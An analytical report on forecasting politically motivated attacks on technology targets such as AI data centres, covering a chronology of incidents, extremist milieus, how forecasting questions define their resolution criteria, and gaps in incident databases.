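# Forecasting Politically Motivated Violence Against Technology Targets

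## What is being forecast and the attacks on record

Politically motivated violence against technology targets means attacks on machines, buildings, companies or individuals because of their link to a technology. Examples range from the English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s to the anarchist cell that set fire to the building site of an artificial intelligence (AI) data centre near Paris in November 2025. Forecasting this violence means estimating how likely an attack is within a stated period, when it might come and how much harm it would do.

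An attack is political when the attacker wants to change policy, society or public opinion, or to punish someone for their part in them. Theft and private quarrels are excluded. Damage to property counts as violence even if nobody is hurt. This matches the FBI's 2002 definition of eco-terrorism, quoted in *Violent Anti-Tech Extremism Has Roots in History* (Abrams, 2026), which covers criminal violence "against innocent victims or property". The FBI's definition also includes threats, but it is better for forecasters to keep threats separate from attacks, since they need to find out how often threats lead to attacks.

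A technology target is infrastructure, a firm, a researcher, an executive or an official that somebody attacks because of a link to a technology. The link can be indirect, as when attackers target a town councillor who voted for a data centre or damage a power line to stop a chip factory. A data centre that a crowd burns during a general uprising is a more doubtful case. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, describes how demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. Their protests were about corruption, inequality and unemployment, so a forecaster who counts the fire is classifying it by what burned rather than by motive.

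Anti-technology extremism is a narrower category, defined by the view that technology is a single threatening system that people must destroy, by violence if necessary. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath has done much to define it, and his *A Silent Escalation* (2026) describes a belief in a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another and in which humans are mere cogs. Most critics of technology do not believe this. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of real public concern. It also distinguishes the extremists from Anti-Tech Revolution, a movement that wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and non-violent means. The definition also leaves out some violence against technology targets, because a person can shoot at an official's house over a data centre without believing in a mega-machine.

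A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened per unit of time or per possible target. A forecaster calculates it from a set of past cases called the reference class, and the choice of class can matter more than the arithmetic. To estimate the chance of arson at a European data centre next year, a forecaster could count past attacks on data centres, which are few. Another option is to count all sabotage by European anarchists, which is more common but often hits railways and power lines. A third is to use the American environmental radicals of the 1990s, who committed many arsons but mostly against other kinds of targets. Each choice gives a different rate, and the data do not show which is right.

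### Who wants forecasts, and why they are hard to make

Police want forecasts so they can decide where to look. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the US Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label* reports that these agencies have begun to treat "anti-tech extremism" as a separate threat category. It is unclear whether they can distinguish it from lawful protest and labour anger.

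Companies want to know whether they in particular will be attacked, and some already spend as if they expect it. SpaceX disclosed that it had paid $4 million in a year to Elon Musk's private security firm, double the figure of two years before, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The same piece reports that the big AI firms are hiring counter-terrorism specialists. An insurer needs to know the expected loss across thousands of sites to set a premium, and it hardly matters which of them are attacked. A local official is concerned with the risk to one house and one family. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) describes a township treasurer in Michigan who resigned in tears at a public meeting after death threats over a planned data centre.

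So far, these customers have mostly received forecasts that give a direction but no numbers. The risk-intelligence firm RANE wrote in *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025) that AI "appears very likely to stoke existing extremist ideologies" and to create new ones, with violence to follow "in the coming years". It set no date and no threshold. A month earlier, Lubrano had warned in an interview with The National (2025) that data centres could become a target for extremists, and the fire near Paris came about three months after the interview. The warning deserves some credit because it seems to have anticipated the fire, but "could" is compatible with any outcome, and a man in Texas had already plotted against an Amazon data centre in 2021.

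Attacks are hard to forecast because they are rare. If attackers hit ten out of 10,000 sites a year, the yearly risk to any one site is one in a thousand, and a forecaster who predicts "no attack" for every site will be right 99.9 per cent of the time without telling the owners anything useful. Rates based on small counts are also unstable. If a reference class holds four attacks in ten years, adding or dropping one doubtful case changes the rate by a quarter. Going further back brings in more cases, but there were far fewer AI data centres in 2015 than in 2026, and far less anger about them, so a long record consists largely of years that do not resemble the present.

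Lubrano (2026) points out in *War Against Technology* that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists, and that existing databases list many such attacks under broader headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". Any chronology is therefore incomplete, and a gap between two dates does not necessarily mean that no attacks occurred between them.

### A chronology

- 1811–1816: The Luddites, skilled English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their trades. By the Lowy Institute's account they first sought negotiation and regulation, and some turned to "collective bargaining by riot" only after repeated failure.
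- 1970: Opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a University of Wisconsin building that housed an army mathematics centre and killed a physicist. Their quarrel was with the war and not with computing.
- 1978–1996: Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against technological society that ended with his arrest.
- 1980–1983: CLODO, a clandestine French group whose name stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, set fires at the offices of computer firms in and around Toulouse.
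- 1980 to about 2012: The Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front carried out a long run of arson and vandalism, chiefly in the United States. They caused no deaths.
- 2011–2017: Individualists Tending Towards the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish name) began in Mexico with mail bombs to nanotechnology researchers and killed a scientist in its first year. In 2017 it sent a parcel bomb to the home of the head of Codelco, the Chilean copper company.
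- 2020: Arsonists burned mobile phone masts in Britain, the Netherlands and elsewhere.
- 2021: US authorities arrested a man who was trying to obtain explosives to destroy an Amazon data centre. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.
- Spring 2025: Attackers hit Tesla dealerships in several European cities after a call on anarchist blogs.
- November 2025: An anarchist cell set fire to the building site of an Equinix data centre at Meudon, outside Paris.
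- January 2026: The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, claimed an attack that blacked out some 45,000 homes in Berlin.
- April 2026: Italian police arrested a man in Rome on 3 April for allegedly preparing terrorist acts that Kaczynski had inspired. Between 6 and 10 April came shots at a councillor's house in Indianapolis, fires in Pisa and near Bourges, and a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.
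- September 2026: About ten people smashed the windows of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.
- September and October 2026: Arsonists attacked sites of the Starlink satellite network in Poland, Bulgaria and Lithuania.

Sources give different totals even for the well-documented parts of this record. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* attributes more than 189 attacks over three decades to the two liberation fronts, and nearly $43 million of damage in one six-year span. Abrams cites the FBI's Operation Backfire, which tied members of the Earth Liberation Front alone to just over 40 criminal acts at a cost of $48 million. The larger sum goes with the smaller number of acts, so the two tallies cannot cover the same thing. For ITS, Lubrano gives 48 attacks, but these are the network's own claims, and HSToday notes that it has falsely claimed several murders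 in the United States.

### Meudon, Pisa, Bourges and Montreal

The site at Meudon was to become the Artificial Intelligence Campus of Equinix, a data centre company. Lubrano reports that the cell published a communiqué after the fire accusing Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. The cell based this on its claim that the company works with a military industry whose AI serves border control and the war in Gaza. Such a statement makes the motive easy to record, but it is also propaganda that gives the reason the attackers want the public to hear.

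Five months later, fires struck the construction site of a new technological centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and several electrical facilities near Bourges in central France. Lubrano dates both attacks to 7 April in one article but puts Bourges on the night of 6 April in the other, perhaps because the attack ran past midnight. Anarchist cells claimed responsibility for both and denounced the ties between technology, research and warfare. The Bourges facilities supplied armament factories, so one could about as reasonably class that attack as anti-war sabotage. They were near three different towns, and a forecaster would count one attack by claim of responsibility but at least three by location. The targets at Meudon and Pisa were unfinished buildings. A forecaster who measured exposure (the number of possible targets multiplied by the time they were at risk)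 from a register of working data centres would miss them.

The Montreal attack happened at about 11.45 pm on 15 September 2026, hours before the opening of an AI conference that Mila had helped to organise. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) gives the police account of several broken windows, graffiti, a group of about ten, and the arrest of a 25-year-old woman nearby. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, adds that the group also vandalised another AI company's building nearby, that one graffito read "burn the data centers", and that police released the woman without conditions. "Ransack" is too strong for what the police described, and "protestors" assumes an identification that the police had not made. The slogan and the timing still make a political motive likely. Whether broken windows belong in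 the same count as the fire at Meudon depends on the threshold for counting an attack. If people report minor damage more often once the subject is in the news, a low threshold will produce a much faster-growing series than a high one.

Other events at data centres that autumn do not belong in a count of this kind. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. That is war between states. On 6 November several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam, as part of a two-day protest across Europe, according to AFP's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). Occupying a site may be trespass, but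 it is protest, and a tally that included it would measure opposition to data centres, which is far more common than violence. Arrest figures have the same defect. Wilkins reports scores of arrests in the United States after people protested or defied officials at local meetings.

### Two tracks

Lubrano divides anti-technology violence into two tracks by target. One is attacks on people who represent technology, mainly researchers and executives. These attacks follow what anarchists have long called propaganda of the deed, the idea that a striking act persuades others by example. Lubrano's examples include the Unabomber's bombings, the killing of the Mexican scientist in 2011, and the Informal Anarchist Federation's 2012 attack that wounded the chief executive of an Italian nuclear engineering group.

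The other track is infrastructure, including data centres, research centres, the power grid and railways. The attackers choose targets strategically, believing that technological civilisation depends on certain installations and that destroying them would hasten its collapse. Researchers call the wish to hasten that collapse accelerationism. The favoured targets change as technology does, which is how Lubrano explains the recent turn towards AI. The harm often spreads well beyond the intended targets. In 2022, anarchists sabotaged the electricity supply in Grenoble to hit two companies, one in microelectronic components and one in semiconductors, and thousands of people and hundreds of other businesses lost power.

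A forecaster has good reason to keep the tracks separate, because sabotage of infrastructure is fairly frequent and seldom injures anyone, whereas attacks on individuals are few and can kill. A single rate for "anti-technology attacks" would describe neither. But some attacks could fall in either track. *War Against Technology* counts the burning of Tesla dealerships as attacks on representatives, because the arsonists were targeting the interests of one man, Elon Musk. *A Silent Escalation* includes "tech companies" in the infrastructure track, which would seem to cover the same fires. The spring of 2025 therefore saw a surge either in attacks on representatives of technology or in property damage, depending on which classification is used.

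Lubrano also draws a prediction from the two tracks. He argues that the strategy is "bent on escalation", because propaganda of the deed invites imitation and accelerationism calls for ever greater disruption. This is persuasive as an account of what the attackers want but weaker as a forecast, because attackers who want to escalate may not be able to. ITS declared war on civilisation itself, yet by Lubrano's own account its activity has ebbed.

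### Three milieus, and attackers who belong to none

In Lubrano's scheme, people with anti-technology views come mainly from three milieus. One is insurrectionary anarchism, whose adherents work in small, loosely connected cells and favour illegal direct action. They believe the state and a "techno-elite" are using technology to turn society into a prison. The cells that claimed the attacks in Meudon, Pisa and Bourges belong to this milieu, as does the Vulkangruppe.

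Eco-extremists side with wild nature against civilisation and, in the case of ITS, against humanity in general. ITS recognises no difference between the guilty and the innocent. HSToday classifies ITS differently, grouping it with the Animal and Earth Liberation Fronts in a broader strand called eco-radicalism. The groups do have similarities, but combining them is a poor way to estimate harm. An average would misrepresent both the Fronts, which avoided killing for three decades, and ITS, which killed in its first year.

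Eco-fascism combines the defence of nature with white supremacy. According to Abrams, its adherents think that technology weakens the tie between people and nature and so endangers the white race. Brenton Tarrant, who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, called himself an eco-fascist. His attack is not counted here because mosques are not technology targets. Lubrano discusses attacks on 5G masts and networks in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands alongside eco-fascism, but does not show that eco-fascists carried them out.

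Kaczynski is a hero in all three milieus, even though he repudiated ITS in 2012 and rejected eco-fascism before his death in 2023. It is more useful to distinguish extremists by their aims than to treat them as one movement because they share a hero. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams and published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, separates extremists who aim only to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those for whom this is a secondary part of an ideology with different ends. Attacks by the second group may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to technology, such as a war or an election.

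Lubrano cites the Altman and Indianapolis cases as examples of violence by individuals without ties to a particular ideology or network. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that such cases point to grievances that "do not map neatly onto familiar ideological" or organisational categories, but warns that no court had yet established the allegations. Two cases are weak evidence for a new type of attacker. If the type is real, however, it matters for forecasting methods, because following known groups and reading their communiqués will not identify these attackers in advance.

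The sabotage of Flock cameras, which American police use to record passing number plates, may be a larger example of the same thing. People on the left and right oppose the cameras, and Abrams describes ordinary citizens among the saboteurs. Extremists have tried to attach themselves to this opposition. In July 2026, a Californian chapter of a white supremacist youth organisation released a video opposing the cameras. Abrams thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that groups will form around hostility to technology alone, and expects established groups to use the public's grievances to recruit.

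The Starlink fires are harder still to classify. The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* (2026) describes the case as of the end of October. Arsonists struck in Poland on 23 September, near Sofia on 9 October and in Vilnius on the night before 18 October. Lithuanian police believe that the same two men, now detained by German police, carried out the Bulgarian and Lithuanian attacks and had links to the perpetrators in Poland. Der Spiegel has connected the Polish suspects to a Turkish criminal gang, and DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* ties those arrests to the fire in Poland. Lithuania's prime minister called the Vilnius attack part of Russia's hybrid warfare. Investigators are looking into a Russian connection but have not established the motive. If the suspicion proves right, the arsonists may have had no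 objection to satellites, and whoever hired them chose the sites because they carry communications for Ukraine. The sites would then be technology targets, but whether the attacks were politically motivated would depend on whether we count the motive of the arsonists or of whoever paid them.

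## Writing a question that events can settle

A forecast that people can score, unlike a warning that an attack "could" happen, needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Whoever writes them has to make several choices, any of which can change the answer from yes to no: what counts as a target, which acts count, what proves the motive, how much harm there must be, whether plots and failed attacks count, where and by when the attack must happen, and which source to use to settle the question.

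On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write, and a question's author usually decides its outcome. Manifold questions about attacks on AI include *Will there be a terrorist attack against OpenAI before 2027?*, *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?*, *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?*, *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035?* and *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked*, which runs to the end of 2029.

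| Question | Acts that count | Motive | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack on OpenAI | An organised terrorist operation, including sabotage and cyber-attacks | The attackers must state that OpenAI was the target | At least one employee dies |
| Attack to oppose AI | Serious physical attacks | In the title only | A realistic chance of serious damage |
| Bombing | Explosions, including military strikes | None | A detonation on the site |
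| Airstrike | Airstrikes outside a wider conflict | None | None stated |
| Data centre hosting AI | Any intentional physical attack | To limit the risks of AI, with written or digital evidence | Over 24 hours of downtime, destroyed hardware or repairs above $50,000 |

### Targets and acts

An AI data centre is hard to define. The bombing question counts a site if credible sources report that it houses dense clusters of AI chips, or if an AI developer or large cloud company uses it for AI. It excludes general cloud sites, including the Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that Iranian drones hit in March 2026. The question about data centres hosting AI requires that at least half of a site's computing be verifiably related to AI, which an outsider can rarely check. Both tests would probably exclude the construction site at Meudon, where no computing had begun. A simpler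 question would count any data centre, finished or not, and require a connection with AI only in the motive clause.

The choice of acts matters just as much. The bombing question excludes arson, so a fire like the one at Meudon would not count even at a working AI data centre. The OpenAI question covers more methods, including cyber-attacks, but it requires an "organized" operation, and traders could dispute whether one man with a firebomb qualifies. None of the five questions counts threats or arrests at public meetings, which Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* as spreading with local opposition to data centres.

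### One airstrike, several answers

In April 2026 a US-Israeli airstrike damaged the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, according to Iranian news agencies cited by Manifold users. The agencies linked the centre to Iran's national AI platform. One user argued that the question about attacks to oppose AI should now resolve as yes, because its rules require only an attack on an "AI-aligned datacenter". Another pointed to the title and the opening quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to prevent AI from causing human extinction and has written of destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. This user argued that the attackers wanted to weaken Iran and did not share his fear of AI. The question's author agreed about their motive but thought that they had still opposed AI development, "just specifically Iranian AI development", and left the outcome undecided.

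The words "to oppose AI" could mean fear of a catastrophe, dislike of AI in general or a wish to deny it to an enemy. A user had raised a similar problem under the question about data centres hosting AI, using the example of an invented theocracy whose morality police used AI to find blasphemy. Manifold's users gave that question a probability of 25 per cent and the one about opposing AI 89 per cent. The two estimates may date from different years, but a rule that might count an act of war could explain much of the gap.

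To exclude wars, the airstrike question requires that a strike not be "part of an existing conflict" that targets many things, including data centres. The question's author added this clause after people had bet, because a user pointed out that Russia's war on Ukraine seemed to have satisfied the original wording. The author offered to compensate those who lost by the change. Users disagreed again after the Sharif strike. One read the clause as excluding only incidental damage in a broad campaign, since otherwise a data centre would count only if it were the first target of a war. Another replied that this reading would include the attacks in Ukraine, which had not counted. Both objections are good, so the clause probably cannot be fixed. An earlier commenter had proposed judging strikes by the reason the attackers gave, which would have avoided the need to define an existing conflict.

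The bombing question covers any explosive strike "at any time before January 1, 2027" but sets no start date or motive. The Sharif strike may already have satisfied its literal wording, although the question's background section discusses later events as if the question were still open.

### What can prove a motive

The name of a crime is a poor indicator of motive. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, federal prosecutors charged a man with attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Neither charge mentions AI. The alleged motive appears in the complaint, which describes a document he was carrying that argued against AI and for killing the heads of AI companies, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). These are allegations, but forecasters can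 write a question about what prosecutors have alleged, which can be resolved without waiting for a verdict.

Some attackers leave direct evidence of their motive, but others leave nothing clear. The PBS NewsHour's *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home and 'No Data Centers' note* (2026) reports that whoever fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis councillor's house left a note reading "No Data Centers". RTO Insider's *Police, FBI Seeking Motive in Nevada Grid Attack* (2026) describes a man who died in an apparent attempt to damage a substation in February 2026. Because he died, no charges against him can help establish his motive. The books in his hotel room ranged from white supremacy to left-wing and environmental extremism, according to iHeart's *Man Crashed Into Power Substation Near Las Vegas In Suspected Terror Attack* (2026), and the sheriff called his exact motive unclear.

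Even when an attacker's motive is clear, it may not be the one the question asks about. In February 2025 police in Tennessee arrested a man for allegedly threatening to burn down a site belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He was allegedly angry at Musk and President Trump, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The Texan who plotted against an Amazon data centre in 2021 hoped to provoke "the oligarchy" and start an uprising, according to the Daily Dot. Both reported motives were political, but neither was an objection to technology. They would therefore meet a question's requirement for a political motive but not for an anti-technology one.

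### Severity, failures, deadlines and judges

The OpenAI question requires the most serious harm. Its author defines "employee" broadly, as anyone whose pay comes from OpenAI, including a security guard supplied by a contractor. But an attack that destroyed an empty OpenAI data centre, or killed a passer-by outside the headquarters, would not count. A "no" would be weak evidence about whether people will attack OpenAI, because most attacks on infrastructure kill nobody.

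The question about opposing AI originally set no threshold except to exclude minor vandalism. In November 2025, after users asked for a definition, the author answered with examples. A mob that broke into a data centre would count even if guards killed its members before they damaged anything. A lone gunman who shot at the building would not count, even if he killed someone, because he could not seriously impair it. Both rulings are defensible if the question is about danger to computing capacity, but a forecaster could not have predicted them from the original text. In April 2026 the author ruled that the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters did not count because it was too minor. Neither building is a data centre, so the author should have excluded the attack for that reason, without considering the damage.

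Plots are also hard to count, because we know mainly about the ones police discover. The 2021 plot ended when the plotter tried to get an explosive device from an undercover FBI employee, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. If plots counted, the answer would depend partly on how many undercover agents were at work, and a successful police operation would look like a rise in violence. The bombing question sensibly excludes plots. A failed attack that starts a fire is different, because it leaves physical evidence whether or not police were watching.

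Even a deadline can be ambiguous. The question about data centres hosting AI has "before December 31, 2029" in its title, but its rules admit events until 11.59 pm that day, so an attack that afternoon would satisfy the rules and contradict the title. "By 2030" could mean by the start of the year or by the end. A terrorism question on another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a complex coordinated terrorist attack (CCTA) in the US* (2026), is much more careful. It numbers the elements of its definition, uses the federal legal definition of "terrorism", requires at least five deaths and includes US airspace and territorial waters. The decision is due on 5 January 2027, only days after the question closes. That may be long enough to count the dead, but investigators can take months to learn a motive.

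The last choice is who decides how the question resolves. The bombing question relies on consensus among major news outlets or on official statements, which works well for establishing that an explosion occurred. The question about data centres hosting AI requires "widespread consensus" about the attackers' aim, which reporters may know no better than anyone else. Whether a specified document exists is a better test.

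### The Mesa substation and other hard cases

On 21 June 2026 police found a badly injured man at an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona. The first account, ABC15's *Man electrocuted after allegedly tampering with equipment at Mesa SRP substation*, mentions burns from electrical equipment but no explosive. Police told FOX 10 Phoenix that the motive was unknown, and the utility reported no power cuts. A forecaster who settled questions using that week's news would have classified the case as trespass.

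Five months later, on 24 November, prosecutors announced that a grand jury had indicted a 23-year-old man. They accuse him of trying to place a homemade bomb on equipment at the substation. The bomb allegedly went off, burned him and started a fire. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted on Arson and Weapons Charges in SRP Substation Bombing* (2026) reports that the substation supplies an Apple data centre and puts the damage at nearly $148,000. The man has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, lists five charges covering arson, burglary, weapons and criminal damage. None is a terrorism charge, and prosecutors have announced no motive.

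The bombing question would exclude Mesa because the explosion was not on the data centre's grounds. The damage was almost three times the $50,000 threshold in the question about data centres hosting AI, but it was to the utility's equipment and apparently did not interrupt the data centre's supply. If a question includes equipment that supplies a data centre, Mesa satisfies every clause except motive, because the data centre may have been the reason for the attack or may simply have been nearby. It would be a mistake to count Mesa as an attack on AI without evidence of the motive.

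The Kathmandu fire raises the opposite problem, since the damage to a data centre is certain but an anti-technology motive is doubtful. On 9 September 2025 demonstrators vandalised and set fire to a business park at Satungal that housed the main data centre of CG Net, an internet provider, according to Nepaliict's *CG Net Data Center Destroyed by Arson Attack* (2025). By the company's account, reported in Dinesh's *CG Net restores internet following outage during Gen Z protests* (2025), a backup site survived but customers lost service nationwide. Other networks mostly kept working, so The Soufan Center's description of the fire as disrupting internet access nationwide is too broad. A second provider, Vianet, lost the use of a data centre that day in a fire at a building it shared with a media group. The unrest had begun with a ban on social media platforms, according to Caixin's *How a Social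 Media Ban Sparked Nepal’s ‘Gen Z’ Revolution* (2025), which hardly suggests hostility to technology.

Theft can also pass a test based on damage alone. In July 2026, thieves took about $100,000 worth of copper wire from a data centre building site in Virginia, according to *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026). If repairs cost as much as the wire, the theft would exceed the $50,000 threshold without any political motive. Attacks on driverless taxis are harder to classify. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) includes burned Waymo taxis in a wave of attacks that it attributes to anti-tech feeling. Some of the fires may have had that motive, but a crowd can also burn a taxi because it is in the street and has no driver to defend it. A question about data centres can exclude taxis in its target clause, but a question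 about technology targets in general would need evidence of motive for each fire.

### A question for 2027

A forecaster can avoid most of these faults by asking whether at least one deliberate fire, shooting or explosion will hit a US data centre, or equipment supplying it, during 2027, with an anti-technology motive stated in a charging document or a credible claim of responsibility.

The criteria for this "2027 question" are:

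- Target: any data centre in the 50 states or the District of Columbia, working or under construction, whether or not it runs AI. Equipment elsewhere, such as a substation, counts if its operator, the authorities or an established news outlet reports that it supplies a data centre. Homes, company offices and vehicles do not count.
- Act: the fire, gunfire or blast must reach the site or the equipment, but there is no minimum damage and nobody need be hurt. Threats, foiled plots, cyber-attacks, thefts and military strikes do not count.
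- Motive: the attacker's stated or alleged reasons must include opposition to AI, to data centres or to another technology. Objections to a data centre's noise, its use of water or its work for an army qualify. Anger at an owner or a government does not qualify by itself.
- Evidence: a charging document means a criminal complaint, an indictment or an affidavit filed with either. A claim of responsibility can be a communiqué, a note at the scene or a text that a dead attacker left, provided that police or an established news outlet treats it as credible.
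- Dates: the attack must happen between 1 January and 31 December 2027, local time, and the evidence must be public by 30 June 2028. Otherwise the answer is no.

The six-month period for evidence is based on the Mesa case. If an attack on 31 December 2027 took as long to become public as the Mesa indictment did, it would be reported in early June 2028.

This wording excludes attacks on people, so the Altman and Indianapolis cases would not count, despite the evidence of motive. Such attacks need a separate question. The wording also misses any arsonist who escapes and stays silent, so a "yes" is less likely than an attack. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of one anti-technology attack on a data centre in 2027 and no chance of more. If half of such attacks produce the required evidence, the right forecast is 20 per cent.

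## Finding and counting incidents

To put a probability on the 2027 question, a forecaster needs to know how often similar attacks have happened. Nobody publishes that figure, so the forecaster has to work it out from lists compiled for other purposes.

### What the existing sources record

The best-known list is the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which goes back to 1970. Its public data appear to stop in June 2021, after the phone mast fires of 2020 but before the recent attacks on AI. A separate Maryland project on terrorism and targeted violence in the United States lost its federal funding in March 2025, according to Michigan Public's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security accused it of "biased and misleading data practices". The project had been the country's only public, centralised collection of such cases.

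Three newer counts fill part of the gap. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) covers the attacks that EU member states reported for 2025. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on a dataset of 750 attacks and plots. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), lists 74 incidents for 2025.

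The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) logs political violence and protest around the world, and CSIS used it as one of its sources. The remaining records come from industry. US electricity companies must report physical attacks and vandalism to the Department of Energy, telecom regulators collect reports of large outages, and trade bodies count damage to their members' networks.

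| Source | Period and area | What it includes | How technology targets appear | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTD | 1970 to June 2021 (1993 missing), worldwide | Violence by non-state actors for a political, economic, religious or social goal, including damage to property | Under broad types such as telecommunications, utilities and business | Everything since mid-2021; foiled plots |
| Europol | Yearly, EU | Completed, failed and foiled attacks that a member state classes as terrorism | Under the attackers' ideology, with some description of targets | Sabotage that a state treats as ordinary crime or as extremism |
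| CSIS | 1994 to 4 July 2025, US | Attacks and plots with a political goal and a broad psychological aim, chiefly those that risk lives | In a field for the target; no ideology is labelled anti-technology | Much damage to property |
| ISD | 2024 and 2025, US | Planned attempts to kill or seriously injure, with signs of extremism or online radicalisation | Only in descriptions of single cases | Attacks aimed purely at property |
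| ACLED | Since 2020 for the US and most of Europe | Political violence, riots and protests | In free-text notes | A searchable motive; consistent coverage of property damage |
| US Energy Department | Since 2000, US | Companies' reports of attacks, vandalism and power disturbances | As grid equipment | Motive, culprit and which customers the equipment serves |
| Telecom regulators and trade bodies | Varies by country | Large outages; theft and damage | As masts, cables and exchanges | Motive; many small incidents |

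CSIS and ISD record motives but leave out much or all of the damage to property, so they tend to miss attacks on technology, which mostly damage property. Electricity and telecom companies record the damage without the motive, because they usually have to report before anyone knows the motive. Trade-body totals also combine sabotage with theft of copper cable, a far more common crime. British operators' count of mast fires in 2020 is more useful because that wave of attacks was easy to recognise.

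### Sabotage missing from the European figures

Europol's count includes attacks on property, so it should be the best source for Europe. Member states reported 45 attacks for 2025: 22 completed, three failed and 20 foiled by police. Twelve were left-wing or anarchist, 11 of them in Italy and one in Greece. All 14 attacks in France were jihadist or right-wing, and all four in Germany were jihadist.

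But the fire at Meudon happened in 2025. Lubrano describes another attack that year, in which saboteurs cut power to about 160,000 homes during the Cannes Film Festival. Their statement said that they were also aiming at "technological factories of great importance" nearby. In Berlin, anarchists set fire to pylons supplying the Adlershof technology park, leaving tens of thousands of households without electricity for days and causing tens of millions of euros in damage. Europol's figures for France and Germany cannot include any of these attacks, probably because Europol follows each state's own classification and describes incidents of "violent extremism" in its text without adding them to the total.

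Italy's large share of the attacks is therefore suspicious. It also had 18 of the 21 left-wing and anarchist attacks in 2024, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. Italian anarchists are certainly active, but the figures probably depend just as much on how readily Italian authorities classify arson as terrorism. The fall from 21 attacks to 12 in a year is poor evidence that sabotage of technology declined.

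A report's year of publication can also be mistaken for the year its data cover. Lubrano gives the left-wing and anarchist share of European attacks in 2025 as 36 per cent. That matches the 21 attacks out of 58 in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025), which covers 2024, so he seems to have used the year of publication. The share for attacks in 2025 was 12 out of 45, or 27 per cent.

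### Why no database of anti-technology attacks exists

Lubrano blames the lack of a comprehensive database partly on how few scholars have worked on the subject. In June 2026, he repeated his call for researchers to recode attacks that existing databases list under other headings. Recoding would not help count Meudon or Adlershof if no official list contains them.

No such database seems to have appeared by early December 2026. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, examines the record of anti-AI violence, which is only part of the subject. Two collections with relevant-sounding names cover other kinds of incident. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents tracks harm that AI systems cause, so an arson attack on a data centre does not fit naturally. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) classifies a police warning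 about violence against AI as a "hazard", on the grounds that AI could plausibly lead to unrest. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists cyber-attacks in which the attackers used AI.

### Coding the motive

Motive coding is the set of rules a dataset's compilers use to decide why someone carried out an attack. Kaczynski should be an easy case, since he published a long manifesto against industrial and technological society, yet Lubrano notes that researchers have frequently classed him as an environmentalist. The label is understandable, because he wrote in defence of wild nature and his last victim was the head of a Californian timber association. But it distorts two counts. A search for anti-technology attacks misses the most famous campaign, and his three killings are counted under environmental extremism, whose American arsonists killed nobody. Compilers can avoid this by recording the target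 and the motive in separate fields and allowing more than one motive.

People who compile incident lists also disagree about what counts as a technology. In August 2025 a man fired at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta to protest against Covid-19 vaccines. Zoschak and Keneally classify the attack as grievance-based. Anyone who considers vaccines a technology would also have to count it as an attack on a technology target, though few people would look for it in that category.

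Other cases have too little evidence. The Indianapolis shooting is recorded as an attack over data centres because of one note, which *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) describes as the only immediate indicator of motive. Without the note, the coder would have known that the councillor had recently backed a data centre, but could not have ruled out the many other reasons people become hostile to councillors.

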